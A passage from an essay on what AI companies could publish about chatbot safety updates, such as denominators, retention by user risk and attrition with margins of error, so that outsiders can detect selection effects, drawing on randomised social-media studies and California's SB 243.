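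### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can't run these checks, but a company could publish enough for them to judge whether selection is a serious problem. Some academic studies already do. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tested a video in which Nigerian celebrities asked people not to post ethnic hatred. They randomised 73,136 users of X who had previously engaged with such posts. Only 45.8% of the treatment group received the video, but the main results include everyone assigned to either group.

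Hateful posts fell by 2.5% over 20 weeks, but all posts fell by 4.6%, so the messages may have made people post less overall rather than post less hatefully. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. The two figures are also hard to compare, because the researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms, which understates percentage changes in small counts. A 10% fall counts as about 5% for someone with one hateful post, but as almost 10% for someone with 400 posts.

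Jahani and colleagues also tested whether people had dropped out of the two groups at different rates. Of the original 80,154 accounts, 7,018 had become inactive before the campaign or inaccessible later. The share was 0.27 percentage points lower in the treatment group, with a p-value of 0.46. Based on these figures, the true difference was probably between 1.0 points lower and 0.4 points higher. That range is more useful than saying the difference was not significant, because that could also be true of an experiment too small to detect anything.

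An attrition test is not enough on its own, since the groups in their study lost similar numbers of accounts while the amount of posting changed. The treatment may even have altered records from before it began. Hateful posts seemed to fall slightly in the treatment group during the two months before the campaign, probably because people who saw the video deleted older posts, as chatbot users can also do with old conversations. The researchers therefore used a baseline that ended in July, four months before the campaign.

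Stray and colleagues, who tested new ways of ranking social media feeds, also compared dropout across groups and found no significant difference. The check mattered because they analysed only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who had installed their browser extension. But equal dropout can hide selection if one version drives away high-risk users and the other drives away the same number of low-risk users. A safety report should therefore break retention down by users' risk before the intervention.

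| What to publish | What it would reveal | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|
| Users, conversations and turns for each version, beside every rate | A change in the denominator | Jahani and colleagues, for hateful posts and all posts |
| Retention and use, by users' risk before the update | Whether the people at highest risk left or cut back | Kalra's TipTop study, by earlier exposure to toxic posts |
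| Results for both models on the same conversations | Whether the replies improved | OpenAI's October 2025 announcement |
| Dropout in each group, with a margin of error | Whether one version drove more people away | Jahani and colleagues; Stray and colleagues |

OpenAI's announcement gave results for both models on the same prompts, but none of the other figures in the table. Australia's regulator, eSafety, has published a count of restricted accounts and survey results for a fixed group of children.

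As passed in 2025, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count has no denominator, and it could fall because fewer users were in danger, because the chatbot had become worse at recognising danger, or because the users in danger had left.

Companies that don't want competitors to see how many users they have or lose could publish ratios between the two versions instead of totals. In the chatbot example, the company would only need to disclose that high-risk users assigned to the new version had 60% fewer conversations than those assigned to the old one.
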